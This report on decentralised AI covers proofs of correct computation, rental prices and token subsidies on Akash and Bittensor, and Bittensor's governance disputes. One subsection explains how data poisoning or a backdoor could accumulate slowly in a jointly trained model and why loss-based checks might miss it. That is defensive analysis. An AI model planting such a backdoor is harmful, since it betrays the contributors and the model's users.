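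RepOps also supports only 32-bit arithmetic, although developers usually train in 16 bits or fewer because it is faster. It works on one GPU at a time, so it could not have checked the work of a Covenant-72B participant that used eight GPUs. The referee will find the right answer if at least one provider is honest, but if all the providers give the same false answer, they never trigger a dispute.

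*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer system that tolerates rounding differences instead of eliminating them. The researchers measured how much results from honest providers vary across four types of GPU. A provider publishes its result, which becomes final unless someone reruns the job, finds a difference larger than normal and opens a dispute. The dispute again narrows to a single operation. Calculating the largest possible rounding error may settle it. If not, a committee repeats the operation and votes.

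TAO added 0.3% to response times. During a dispute, a challenger had to do 0.39 to 1.24 times the computation needed to run the model once. In simulated attacks, the theoretical limits let through up to 2.4% of attempts to change a language model's output, while the tighter measured limits let through none. But the measured limits require a committee with an honest majority, and someone still has to rerun jobs to detect problems.

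### How large a deposit deters cheating

Spot checks and disputes catch only some cheats, so the penalty has to make up for the rest. Suppose a network checks a randomly chosen share *p* of all jobs. Cheating saves *c* per job, and a cheat who is caught loses both that saving and a deposit *D*. On average, a cheat gains (1 − *p*)*c* and loses *pD*, so cheating does not pay when

$$pD > (1-p)c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad D > \frac{1-p}{p}\,c.$$

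Say a job costs $1.00 with the promised model and $0.40 with a smaller one, so that cheating saves $0.60.

| Share of jobs checked | Smallest deposit that deters cheating |
|---|---|
| 1% | $59.40 |
| 5% | $11.40 |
| 20% | $2.40 |

The calculation assumes that every check is accurate, that providers cannot predict which jobs the network will check, and that the network can take the deposit. It also assumes that providers cheat only to save money.

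In Yao and colleagues' version, a caught cheat keeps the saving, and honest providers sometimes lose their deposits by mistake. If *d* is the chance of catching a cheat and *ε* the chance of penalising an honest provider, the penalty must exceed *c*/(*d* − *ε*). With a 5% chance of catching a cheat and no mistakes, that threshold is $12. If honest providers face a 1% risk of being penalised on each job, it rises to $15. They then lose an average of 15 cents per job, and a fee of $1.15 would only just cover their costs.

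The deposit also has to cover every job that could still be checked. A provider that cheated on 100 jobs with a single $11.40 deposit would keep about $57 in savings from the 95 unchecked jobs. Large deposits favour wealthy participants, which works against the aim of spreading power. Frequent checks allow smaller deposits but add work that someone has to pay for. Rerunning 5% of jobs in full adds 5% to the network's work, while checking the same share at three to five times the normal speed adds 1% to 1.7%.

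### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a provider performed a calculation correctly without revealing private data such as the model's weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without disclosing them. It then rewrites the model's calculation as a huge set of equations between whole numbers, works out every intermediate value and commits to those too. Random challenges test the equations together, so a false value anywhere will almost certainly cause a failure. Checking the proof usually takes seconds or less, and nobody needs to rerun the model, trust the provider or require a deposit.

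Producing the proof takes most of the computation. AI chips are fast at low-precision arithmetic, but proofs need exact arithmetic on larger numbers and must account for every intermediate value. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model involves about 2.9 terabytes of data in GPU memory, processed one layer at a time. The table combines that survey with measurements from *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) and *zkLLMPoT* (2026).

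| System | Model size (parameters) | What the proof covers | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 2,048 word pieces | 803 seconds |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 word pieces | 92.5 seconds |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, of which 16 billion are active | 1,024 word pieces | about 9 seconds each, in batches of 24 |
| VeriLoRA | 3 to 13 billion | one fine-tuning step | 122 to 249 seconds |
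| zkLLMPoT | 0.125 to 13 billion | a trained model's performance on 512 word pieces | 16 to 131 seconds |

The cost of proofs has fallen quickly. In February 2025 Arun and colleagues put it at 10,000 or more times that of the original calculation. Sable now takes 41 to 50 times as long to produce a proof as the model takes to run. For a request of 4,096 word pieces, the proof costs 6.4 cents, compared with about 0.15 cents for the answer itself at the same GPU prices. Proofs are still far too expensive for routine use, but a customer might pay for one to check an important decision or carry out an occasional audit.

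Some older estimates exaggerate the difficulty. Ong and colleagues assumed a separate proof for every word piece, so they calculated that zkLLM would take weeks to prove an answer of 2,000 word pieces. Newer systems prove a whole answer at once.

The fastest systems have important limits. Sable proves the work of a whole-number version of the model. This version chooses the same likeliest word piece as the original only 86.3% of the time, though it scores almost as well on the standard tests Solberg ran. Sable's proofs take up more than 100 megabytes. They are also not zero-knowledge and would reveal a private model's weights after about 20,000 requests, so Sable suits open-weight models. FlashProve, from Anthropic, hides the weights, but by default each proof covers only the next word piece after a passage. It can also check a whole answer against a looser standard, but it does not check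 the random choices or whether the provider cut the answer short.

In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all its intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds and later reveals a selection of them. On the same model, zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof. The faster method gives a weaker guarantee, which relies partly on experimental evidence that other models would produce recognisably different values.

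Proving training is much harder. A proof for one fine-tuning step takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself, according to Xia and colleagues. zkLLMPoT avoids that delay by proving how well the finished model performs on text an auditor chooses, however long its training took. This proof cannot show what the participants did during training.

### Secure hardware

Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip calculates a hash of the software loaded there and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. A customer can check the signature and compare the hash with that of the promised program. This avoids duplicate work and lengthy proofs, and Xia and colleagues describe it as fast.

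Secure hardware also requires customers to trust the chip maker and its design. Yao and colleagues warn that it can run more slowly, and that attackers may extract secrets through side channels, such as the time a chip takes or the power it uses. Such attacks are a greater risk in a network of strangers, because someone who wants to cheat may have the machine at home. A flaw in a popular chip could undermine thousands of supposedly independent nodes at once. Relying on Nvidia's signatures would also give a company at the centre of the AI industry a say in which machines count as trustworthy.

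### Slow corruption of a shared model

Deposits are less effective against someone who wants to damage a model, because that person may be willing to lose money. Arun and colleagues name two risks: poisoning the training data and planting a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only in particular circumstances. Either could happen gradually over many rounds of training.

Gauntlet's defences work best against damage that is large or obvious. Lidin and colleagues found that rescaling, which limits the influence of any one update, greatly reduced the effect of bad participants. But it does not limit the combined effect of many updates. LossScore measures average performance on small samples of ordinary text, so it could miss a behaviour that such text rarely triggers. The simulations by Lidin and colleagues tested a participant that had fallen behind and one that did extra work,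 neither of which was a saboteur.

TAO's results are more reassuring. Yao and colleagues found that small errors within the permitted limits did not naturally build up into a wrong answer. But these results concern a finished model, whereas training works by accumulating small changes. Researchers have developed stronger ways to combine updates from untrustworthy participants, but Lidin and colleagues report that many add considerable work or slow the model's learning.

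## Who pays for decentralised computing, and can it serve models at a competitive price?

"Decentralised inference" refers to two different services. One is a market in which many owners rent out whole servers, each able to run a complete model. Akash, io.net and Bittensor's Chutes work this way. The other splits a single model among many machines, so that each holds only a few layers. Petals, a volunteer system, is the best-known example. The markets can undercut the large cloud companies, though most of the funding for Chutes has come from newly issued tokens rather than customers. Split models are much slower, but they could let a network run a model that no participant can copy.

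### Why a split model answers slowly

A language model needs each word piece before it can start the next. If ten machines share a model and each hop between them takes 50 milliseconds, one word piece takes

$$10 \times 50\ \text{ms} = 0.5\ \text{seconds}.$$

One user therefore gets two word pieces per second and waits two and a half minutes for an answer of 300. Using fewer machines would shorten the wait, but faster chips would not, because this calculation already leaves out computing time. Petals reached six word pieces per second with a 70-billion-parameter model, according to *Unextractable Protocol Models*. That speed allows about 170 milliseconds per trip, or roughly three hops.

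The delay slows each user's request more than it reduces the network's total output. While one person's data is in transit, the machines can work on other requests, so a split model could still handle a lot of work that nobody is waiting for, such as labelling documents overnight. Splitting works poorly for conversation and for models that reason at length before they answer.

Toth and Oprisa try to remove the problem by changing the model. In BlockTrain, each trip through the machines refines a whole passage instead of producing one word piece. Their system served a 75.8-billion-parameter model from three machines on the public internet, and it was faster than a conventional model split across machines. But the models they trained on real text were far smaller, so the speed test does not show that a model of that size would write well.

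Batching, or answering many requests at once, gives large operators another advantage. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per weight takes up 140 gigabytes. A server with eight H100s can read about 27 terabytes per second from memory, so it needs about 5 milliseconds to fetch all the weights but only about 0.02 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one word piece. With a single user, the chips spend nearly all their time waiting for weights.

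If 100 people are using the model, one fetch can serve a word piece to each of them, and the cost per word piece falls almost a hundredfold. In practice the gain is smaller, because the chips must also fetch stored data for each conversation. An independent operator with a whole server can batch requests too, but it needs enough customers at the same moment, which a popular service has all day.

### What an hour on a chip costs

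Akash Network has advertised savings of 70% to 85% compared with SageMaker, Amazon's managed service for running AI models. The two products are not equivalent, because a customer who rents a bare machine must set up and maintain the software. Comparing prices for the same chip is fairer. The table's figures come from *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), which Akash published. The Akash price is an average of bids on 3 November, and the others are list prices from 12 September.

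| Provider | Version of the H100 | Price per GPU-hour | Saving with Akash |
|---|---|---|---|
| RunPod (community) | PCIe, the slower version | $1.99 | none |
| Akash | SXM5 | $2.73 | |
| Lambda | SXM5 | $3.99 | 32% |
| CoreWeave | SXM5, eight at a time | $6.16 | 56% |
| Amazon | SXM5 | $6.88 | 60% |
| Google | SXM5, eight at a time | $11.06 | 75% |
| Microsoft | SXM5, eight at a time | $12.29 | 78% |

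The saving is close to 80% only when compared with the most expensive list price in the table. Lambda, an ordinary cloud company that specialises in AI, also undercuts Amazon, by 42%. Much of the saving therefore comes from avoiding the three largest cloud companies, which a customer can do without using a decentralised network.

Few large customers pay list prices. IntuitionLabs found that Amazon charged $5.97 per hour for H100s booked in advance as "Capacity Blocks". Narahari reports that Amazon and Microsoft commonly sell spare capacity for 60% to 80% below list price, which for Amazon would be $1.38 to $2.75 per hour. They can take those machines back at short notice. A three-year commitment costs about $1.73 per hour across the market. The larger companies also offer security certifications and a choice of regions that some customers need.

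SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise in GPU rental prices in early 2026 to demand for Anthropic's models, heavier use of open-weight models and new money for AI start-ups. Fortune (2026) reported that by August CoreWeave was renting out even its older chips at prices last seen years earlier. A shortage brings customers to decentralised markets, but it also gives chip owners better offers elsewhere.

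### How much the markets are used

Akash is small. In the first quarter of 2026 it averaged 58 active providers and 334 available GPUs, and customers were using 84 of them, according to TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value*. That is 25%, although the same article gives utilisation as 33.7%. Customers paid $253,250 that quarter, 45% less than in the previous one. By late June, 119 of 249 GPUs were in use, according to indiebuidl's *Akash Network AKT* (2026).

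Revenue then recovered from $2,297 per day in February to $4,950 in May, according to Akash Network's *PIP Spot and Reservation Revenue Share Proposal* (2026). CoreWeave's revenue in the second quarter was $2.58 billion, or about $28 million per day, roughly 5,700 times the May figure.

Networks can advertise far more machines than are active. Wu (2026), in *Where AI meets blockchain*, found 327,000 registered devices on io.net, but only about 2,000 to 7,000 active on a typical day. The registered total included old registrations and fake devices from an attack in 2024. Usage figures for Chutes also differ widely. TAO Daily's *Why Chutes?* claims more than 160 billion word pieces per day, while Own Your Mind, an independent blog, gives 6.8 billion for April 2026. The blog could not establish whether demand had fallen or the higher figure had never been accurate.

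### Who pays the contributors

Akash providers charge customers in dollars, but the network's treasury has also paid to bring in machines. The treasury receives half of newly issued AKT, Akash's token, according to Own Your Mind. Akash Network's *Provider Incentive Pilot 3* lists commitments of about $10.3 million for 808 GPUs, which works out at about $1.86 per hour for the H100s. Overclock Labs, which manages the programme, returned nearly 500,000 AKT earned by the GPUs, worth about $365,000 at the June 2026 price.

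The treasury looks closer to covering its costs at 2026 prices. If it pays $1.86 per hour for an H100 and customers pay $2.73, it breaks even when the GPU is rented 68% of the time, or 76% after the 10% management fee that Overclock Labs proposed. The treasury's GPUs were in use 72% of the time in May. But a new one-year H100 contract cost $2.35 per hour by March, which raises the break-even point to 96%, including the fee. Akash Network's *PIP3.5* proposed more treasury funding to prevent a drop in capacity as earlier contracts ran out.

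Since March 2026 Akash has also tied its token, AKT, to customer spending. The network uses each payment to buy AKT, which it destroys, and then issues new AKT when the provider collects its money. A $100 payment at $0.50 per token destroys 200 tokens. If the price rises to $0.625 before the provider collects, the network issues only 160 tokens, but if it falls to $0.40, the network issues 250. The scheme may support the token's price while use is growing, but it does not make customers pay more for computing.

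Chutes depends far more on new tokens. BlockEden.xyz (2026) reports that Chutes claims to be 85% cheaper than centralised providers, but also cites an independent estimate that without the subsidy it would cost 1.6 to 3.5 times as much as they do. By these figures, customers pay only 4% to 9% of what the service costs. Low use may explain part of the gap. TAO Daily, which promotes the network, says Chutes ran at 20% to 30% of capacity, which would raise the cost of each request because idle machines must be paid for too.

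The size of the subsidy relative to revenue depends on what counts as revenue. In March 2026 the research firm Pine Analytics estimated that outside customers paid Chutes $1.3 million to $2.4 million per year. AMBCrypto reports Pine's estimate that Chutes also received new tokens worth about $52 million per year, which makes the subsidy 22 to 40 times revenue. DefiLlama, which tracks blockchain finances, records $3.5 million in revenue from January to August, or $5.3 million per year at the same pace, which makes the subsidy about ten times revenue. DefiLlama's total includes "sponsored" services on Bittensor, so some of the money may not have come from outside customers.

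The people who run the machines, called miners, receive only part of this subsidy. *Bittensor and TAO* estimates that about 41% of Bittensor's new tokens by value go to miners, another 41% to validators and their backers, and 18% to the owners of the individual services, called subnets. On that split, Chutes' miners would receive about $21 million per year, still four times the higher revenue figure. *State of Bittensor* (Gaspar, 2026) reports that Chutes spends all or most of its revenue on buying back its own token, so customers' money reaches miners only indirectly. Gaspar owns a business that benefits from interest in Bittensor.

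Published figures for the whole of Bittensor vary even more. Wu gives revenue of $43 million for the first quarter of 2026, while *Bittensor and TAO* estimates that outside customers pay $3 million to $15 million in a full year. The lower estimate is more plausible, because Chutes, the leading subnet, took in only $1.4 million in the first quarter, and the other subnets together would have to have earned about 30 times that to reach Wu's total. Gaspar's figure of $17 million per year consists of registration and transaction fees, which people pay to use the blockchain rather than to buy AI services.

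Wu points out that Amazon, Microsoft and Google also subsidised their cloud businesses at first. CoreWeave still lost $626 million in the second quarter of 2026, about a quarter of its revenue. A subsidy ten times as large as revenue is a much bigger bet on future demand. TAO holders bear that subsidy, because their share of the total supply shrinks each time the network issues new tokens.

### What happened when Bittensor halved its issuance

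On 15 December 2025 Bittensor cut its daily issuance from 7,200 TAO to 3,600. Fortune (2025) valued all TAO at $2.7 billion that day. With 10.5 million tokens in existence, each was worth about $257, so the network had been issuing about $675 million worth per year. Supporters of a halving hope that scarcity will raise the price enough to offset the smaller number of tokens. *Bittensor and TAO* gives a later price of $246. At that price, issuance was worth about $323 million per year, so the dollar value of the subsidy had also roughly halved.

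The effect on miners was less direct. They earn a subnet's own token, which they can exchange for TAO in a shared pool. Gaspar explains that the halving cut the new TAO and subnet tokens added to the pools, but not the number of tokens each subnet awarded to its participants. TAO Daily similarly objects that the subsidy estimates treat new TAO as if it went straight to participants.

The objection is right about the mechanism, but miners still need somebody to buy what they sell. Suppose a simple pool contains 1,000 TAO and 10,000 subnet tokens, so that each token is worth 0.1 TAO. The pool keeps the product of the two quantities constant. A miner who sells 1,000 tokens receives

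$$1{,}000 - \frac{1{,}000 \times 10{,}000}{11{,}000} \approx 91\ \text{TAO},$$

and the next seller faces a price 17% lower. New TAO from the network or purchases by investors can push the price back up. After the halving, the network supplied less of that support.

Chutes survived the change. Its monthly revenue stayed between $440,000 and $495,000 from January to May, then fell below $390,000 for the next three months. The falling value of its token may be a greater threat to miners. DefiLlama shows that it fell 35% in the 30 days to 26 November 2026. Elsewhere on Bittensor, many miners earned almost nothing. According to Gaspar, 67 of the 128 subnets were destroying at least 99% of their miners' rewards in April, partly because this reduced selling and could bring a subnet more new TAO.

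Pine warned that at the next halving Chutes would have to roughly double its prices, lose miners or rely on an even larger subsidy. TAO's next halving comes after another 5.25 million tokens, which takes about four years at 3,600 per day, so AMBCrypto's forecast of late 2026 or 2027 is too early. But the subnets' own tokens have separate halvings, which will cut miners' rewards directly, and Gaspar expects the first as early as 2027. Chutes' token reaches its first halving at 10.5 million units and had reached 6.5 million by late November.

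### Why an open model earns its trainers little

Token rewards are especially important for decentralised training because trainers have no obvious way to charge for a model that anyone can download for free. Suppose a network spends $10 million on training and expects to serve 10 trillion word pieces. If serving costs $1 per million word pieces, the network has to charge $2 per million to cover both costs. A rival can download the same weights, charge $1.05 and make a profit without paying the people who trained the model.

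Large companies can afford to give models away if they earn money from something else, such as cloud computing. Governments and charities can also pay for open models as a public good. A network of strangers who expect payment has neither source of funding by default. *Unextractable Protocol Models*, from Pluralis Research, argues that such a network can cover large training costs only if people have to pay it to use the model.

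Pluralis proposes to split the model so that no participant ever holds all the weights. Splitting it once is not enough, because a participant could keep leaving and rejoining under new names until it had copied every stage. This is a form of Sybil attack, in which someone uses many false identities to gain an advantage in a network. If an attacker controls a fraction *p* of the nodes, the network has *R* copies of each of *S* stages, and it reassigns nodes at random at every time step, the chance of collecting all the stages within *T* steps is

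$$\left[1-(1-p)^{RT}\right]^S.$$

With 0.1% of the nodes, ten copies and 20 stages, the attacker's chance reaches 99.9% after 1,000 steps.

The defence is to keep changing the weights in ways that cancel out. Suppose one stage ends by multiplying by 6 and the next begins by multiplying by 5, for a combined effect of 30. The network doubles the first number and halves the second, giving 12 and 2.5. Later it triples the first and divides the second by three, giving 36 and about 0.83. The product is still 30 after each change. But someone who copied the first stage after the first change and the second stage after the second change would have 12 and 0.83, which multiply to about 10.

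Real stages use large matrices instead of single numbers. If *V* is the last matrix of one stage and *U* the first matrix of the next, the network picks a random invertible matrix *T* and makes the changes

$$V \rightarrow VT, \qquad U \rightarrow T^{-1}U, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad (VT)(T^{-1}U) = VU.$$

The two participants then discard *T*. In tests on models with 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, changing the weights this way 10,000 times left the output almost the same. Changing them every 30 seconds increased response time by about 3% and GPU memory use by 10%.

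An attacker now needs to cover every stage within three consecutive time steps. The attacker with 0.1% of the nodes has a chance of less than one in 10<sup>30</sup> of doing so in any three steps. With 3% of the nodes, the chance rises to about one in 28,000 by the same formula, so at 30 seconds per step an attacker would succeed in about ten days on average. Pluralis suggests keeping each node in the stage it first receives, which would slow the attack.

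Another test involved an attacker who had collected every stage at the wrong times and tried to repair the mismatched model by training it further. This took at least 60% of the computing power needed to train the model from scratch. All the tests ran on single machines, not on a real network, and the scheme assumes that most participants are honest.

### What a model nobody can download would cost

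The code and training data can stay public under this scheme, but users lose most of what makes an open-weight model useful. They could not run it at home, adapt it privately or keep a copy in case the network closed. Researchers could not examine the weights. Many contributors would share the power to make a model, but whoever governs the network could still raise prices or change terms, and users could not take the model elsewhere.

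Secrecy would not guarantee customers either, because people will pay extra for an unextractable model only if it is better than the free ones, and no decentralised network has yet trained a better one. The model would also have to run in pieces, which would cause the same delays that slow down Petals. Putting the pieces in data centres close to each other would make the model faster but the network less decentralised.

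### Privacy on a stranger's machine

A proof that a provider ran the promised model does not stop the provider from reading the customer's request. In April 2026 Own Your Mind warned that Akash providers could in theory inspect the programs and data on their machines, because Akash did not encrypt them during computation. Ordinary cloud companies could often do the same, but their owners are known, they sign contracts, and they have reputations to protect. An Akash customer may know much less about the person who owns the machine.

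Secure hardware could reduce the privacy risk. Akash announced such protection, which it calls "confidential compute", in a July 2026 post that appears on Simplify's *Akash Network* page, but it had not yet built in the remote check that would let customers confirm the protection is in place. Splitting a model across machines does not guarantee privacy, because the machine with the first layers can usually reconstruct the user's words from the data it receives.

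### The move towards ordinary cloud services

Several of these businesses now look more like the companies they set out to replace. Akash's customers can pay in dollars by credit card, and Akash Network's *GPU Rental Pricing* lists dedicated clusters with guaranteed uptime. Akash Network's *Q4 2025 Report* describes AkashML, a service that runs models for customers so they don't have to rent machines. Overclock Labs proposed keeping 30% of the revenue from reserved machines, partly to pay for a sales operation and to cover the risk of missing its guarantees.

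io.net's original plan set aside 300 million tokens to reward suppliers and long-term holders over about 20 years, according to Yellow. BlockEden.xyz (2026) reports that the network now fixes suppliers' pay in ordinary currency, which protects them from swings in the token's price. If customers pay less than the fixed rate, the network must cover the difference.

These changes make the services easier to use and give suppliers a steadier income. They also put a company back between the customer and the independent owner, where it can set prices, handle complaints and refuse business. Home users play a small part in the market so far. Akash's providers have mostly been data-centre operators, although in February 2026 Akash began testing a way to connect home GPUs. An RTX 4090 gaming GPU rented half the time at the average price of $0.36 per hour would earn about $130 per month before electricity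 and fees.

Bitcoin mining companies, the optimists' model for a paid network, have found that AI businesses will pay more for their power. Wu counts more than $70 billion in announced contracts between publicly listed mining companies and AI businesses, including a $9.7 billion deal between IREN and Microsoft. Eleven of these mining companies have committed about 2,700 megawatts to AI. They mainly supply the electricity, cooling, buildings and grid connections that AI companies lack.

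## Who controls the networks that call themselves decentralised?

Bittensor has room for more than 30,000 participating accounts, but any two of three keyholders can change the software those accounts depend on. Counts of machines and participants measure only who owns the machines. Control of such a network has at least four other parts: who can change the software, who admits participants, who directs the money, and who makes the rules.

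### How Bittensor decides who gets paid

Each of Bittensor's 128 subnets can have up to 256 participants, according to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026). A subnet's owner decides what task the miners perform and how the validators test their work. Almost anyone can apply to be a miner, so admission is the most open part of the system.

Validators often disagree about a miner's work, and a procedure called Yuma Consensus combines their scores. It gives each validator a weight equal to its stake, the TAO it has locked up, including tokens that other holders have lent it. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, set out the formulas. If validator *i* holds a share *S*<sub>i</sub> of the stake and gives miner *j* the score *W*<sub>ij</sub>, then

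$$\bar{W}_j = \max\Big\{w : \sum_{i:\,W_{ij}\ge w} S_i \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\Big\}, \qquad R_j = \sum_i S_i \min(W_{ij}, \bar{W}_j).$$

The first formula gives the highest score supported by validators who hold at least half the stake. The second reduces any higher score to that level and adds up the results. Each miner's pay is proportional to its total, *R*<sub>j</sub>.

Suppose three validators hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake and score a miner 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. The ceiling is 0.8, and the miner's stake-weighted total is 0.56. If the first validator instead holds 60% and the others 30% and 10%, the ceiling and the total both drop to 0.2, even though the other two validators rated the miner highly. The rule stops validators with a minority of the stake from inflating a friend's score, but it lets a validator with most of the stake keep any miner's score low.

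Validators also earn more when their scores agree with the stake-weighted result. This discourages careless or dishonest scoring, but it tempts validators to copy the largest validator's scores instead of testing the work themselves.

### Three keys

The blockchain that records all this is much less open than the subnets. According to Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing*, the Rao Foundation runs the machines that write the chain, and only approved machines can add to it. A three-member body called the Triumvirate holds the "sudo" keys, which give it the sole power to pause or upgrade the chain if two members agree. All three work for the Opentensor Foundation, which launched Bittensor and has not published their names.

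Bittensor's *Governance*, part of the network's own documentation, confirms that the Triumvirate holds these powers and that token holders currently have no vote on the blockchain. They once had an indirect vote through a senate. Bittensor's *Governance* (2024) described a senate made up of the validators with the most stake, more than half of whom had to approve each proposal, and presented it as the first stage of a move to community ownership. The developers have since removed the senate from the software, so on paper the founders' organisation now faces fewer checks than it did in 2024.

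Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) sets out a design for a replacement. One of up to 20 approved proposers submits a change, and the Triumvirate has seven days to accept it. If it does, the change goes to a review body of at most 32 members. Sixteen seats go to the accounts with the most stake and 16 to the owners of the subnets with the highest token prices. The change takes effect within two days unless at least 51% of the reviewers vote against it.

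Proposals pass unless at least 17 of the 32 reviewers object within two days, so the 16 largest stakeholders could all object and still lose. The Triumvirate must approve every proposal before it reaches the reviewers, including any proposal to replace the Triumvirate's members. The plan would let outsiders block some changes, but not make one that the Triumvirate opposed.

Even this was not yet in operation when Learn Bittensor updated the plan in August 2026. Gaspar reports that in February, Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves was aiming for fully decentralised governance by the end of the year. By June, according to Blockworks, his target was around December 2027.

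### Who holds the stake

The most detailed study of ownership covers the period before Bittensor introduced subnet tokens. Lui and Sun collected 6.66 million daily records from 121,567 wallets on all 64 subnets then active, from March 2023 to 12 February 2025. The table gives figures for the median subnet.

| | Top 1% of all wallets | Top 1% of validators' wallets |
|---|---|---|
| Share of stake | 90% | 66% |
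| Share of rewards | 24% | 69% |

The 90% figure somewhat overstates how concentrated control was, because most wallets belonged to miners, who do not need a large stake to do their work. The validators' figures better reflect who controlled the scoring, and they are still very high. In daily snapshots, the largest 1% to 2% of wallets typically held a majority of a subnet's stake, which means three to five wallets in a full subnet of 256 participants.

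One owner can spread tokens over many wallets, which would make the true concentration higher than the wallet figures show. A validator may also hold tokens on behalf of thousands of people, so ownership may be wider than it appears, although the validator still submits the scores.

Lui and Sun, who work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI company, also argue that stake determines pay far more than quality does. For validators, the correlation between stake and reward was 0.80 to 0.95, which is unsurprising because the reward formula uses their stake. For miners, reward had a correlation of 0.50 to 0.80 with stake but only 0.10 to 0.30 with validators' trust in their work. The miners' result is harder to interpret because their pay depends on the validators' stake, not their own. Part of the correlation may come from successful miners keeping their earnings staked.

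Nobody has repeated the study on this scale since the February 2025 change, but newer figures still show heavy concentration. In May 2026, Gaspar found that the 20 to 50 largest holders owned most of the circulating tokens in many subnets. In more than a third of subnets, the top 20 holders accounted for much of a week's trading. Half of all TAO was staked to the network as a whole and about a fifth to particular subnets. Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange that holds its customers' tokens, was the second-largest validator for the network-wide stake.

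Before February 2025, the 64 largest validators decided how much new TAO each subnet received. The market now sets the amount, which since November 2025 has depended on how much TAO people move into or out of a subnet's token, averaged over roughly 87 days. This took a formal power away from a small group of validators, but anyone with enough tokens can still raise or lower a subnet's income by buying or selling.

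### Why votes weighted by tokens favour large holders

When each token carries one vote, a large holder can win without owning a majority, because most small holders do not vote. *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance* (Beccuti and Schneider, 2026) explains that studying a proposal takes time and skill, while one small holder has little chance of changing the result. If a proposal would raise the value of a $2.4 billion network, such as Bittensor in May 2026, by 1%, someone with 5% of the tokens would gain $1.2 million. Someone with $2,400 worth would gain $24, which would barely cover the time spent reading the proposal.

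Low turnout then multiplies the large holder's influence. A holder with a share *h* of all tokens can outvote everybody else combined if the fraction of the remaining tokens that vote is below

$$\frac{h}{1-h}.$$

With 10% of the tokens, a holder wins alone if fewer than 11% of the others vote. With 20%, the threshold is 25%.

Small holders can delegate their votes to a representative who studies the proposals. This saves effort but concentrates voting power, and someone has to pay the representatives. Beccuti and Schneider, who work for the foundation behind the Cardano blockchain, show that a fixed budget shared among many representatives gives each too little reason to become informed. They propose paying only those who join a sufficiently large winning side. In their model, this can reward honest voting, but dishonest voting can also persist because people may vote for whatever they expect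 others to choose. Bittensor's validators face a similar incentive, since their pay depends on agreeing with one another.

Supporters of token voting can reply that large holders lose the most from bad decisions. Token voting also resists fake accounts, because splitting 100 tokens among ten wallets still gives 100 votes. Most attempts to reduce large holders' power lose that protection. If a wallet's votes equalled the square root of its tokens, 100 tokens would give 10 votes in one wallet but about 32 if split evenly among ten.

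The same problem affects Lui and Sun's main proposal, which is to ignore any stake above that of the 88th-percentile wallet. In their data, this raised the share of wallets needed for a majority to about 20%. But they applied the cap to past records, when nobody had a reason to divide their tokens among wallets. Once the cap existed, a large holder could avoid it by doing so, unless registration was expensive or the network could detect that the wallets had one owner.

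### Covenant AI leaves

Covenant AI ran three subnets: Templar, where it trained Covenant-72B; Basilica, which supplied computing power; and Grail, which was for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. On 9 April 2026 its founder, Sam Dare, announced on X that the company was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported that Dare called the promise that no single entity controls the network "a lie". Dare, formerly of the Opentensor Foundation, accused Steeves of controlling the Triumvirate in practice and deploying changes without process or consensus.

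Dare also made four specific accusations, which Steeves answered the next day. The table draws on The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) and TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism*.

| Dare's accusation | Steeves's reply |
|---|---|
| Steeves suspended the new tokens going to the three subnets. | He has no power to do so. He sold some of his tokens in the subnets because they were not running, which affected their income as any holder's sale would. |
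| He removed the team's power to moderate its community channels. | He briefly stopped Dare from deleting "genuine, honest criticism", then restored the power. Dare remained a moderator throughout. |
| He declared the subnets' infrastructure obsolete without any process. | He was not sure what this meant. Dare had declared his own channel obsolete. |
| He used large, visible token sales to apply pressure. | The sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams, and he has the same right to trade as anyone else. |

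Steeves did not respond to the broader claim that he controlled the Triumvirate. He had stepped down as the Opentensor Foundation's chief executive in February and now works as a developer at the Rao Foundation. Because the Triumvirate's members are anonymous, outsiders cannot check whether they act independently of him.

Dare and Steeves agree that Steeves sold tokens and that selling reduces a subnet's income, but they disagree about why he sold and how much. The formula averages flows over months, so a small sale would normally lower a subnet's income gradually, and the sales alone are not enough to support Dare's word "suspended". Steeves says he had no privilege beyond that of other holders, but he could still have had power over Covenant AI, because Bittensor's rules let a rich enough holder put pressure on a subnet without special permission.

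Within hours of the announcement, Dare sold subnet tokens worth about 37,000 TAO, or roughly $10 million, according to TAO Daily. TAO fell from about $337 to a low of $262, and other investors in the three subnets lost much more. Many community members saw the announcement as cover for cashing out. The owner of another subnet said that Steeves had built the first versions of Templar and Grail, given Dare the Templar owner's key for free and helped fund the work. Dare's profit is a reason to doubt his motives, but Bittensor's own documents support his central complaint that a very small group can change the network without a vote.

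### What changed afterwards

Steeves proposed requiring owners to lock up their tokens to keep a subnet, so that investors would see an owner's departure coming. Under this "conviction" system, other holders can also lock tokens and compete for ownership. According to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*, a subnet can be taken over once it is more than a year old and 10% of its tokens are locked. The Triumvirate had to use its keys to switch takeovers on.

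Some holders feared that a rich attacker could use the system to seize a subnet. In TAO Daily's *Bittensor Community Presses Const on the Conviction Upgrade*, Steeves replied that the attacker's tokens would be locked while everyone else could sell, leaving the attacker with tokens that had lost value. Validators could also refuse to cooperate. These defences should deter an attacker who wants to make money, but they give less protection against a competitor that would accept a loss to disable the subnet, and the second defence depends on the same concentrated group of validators. Manifold Labs' *Conviction Will Be Quiet* predicts that most subnets will stay below the 10% threshold and keep their existing owners.

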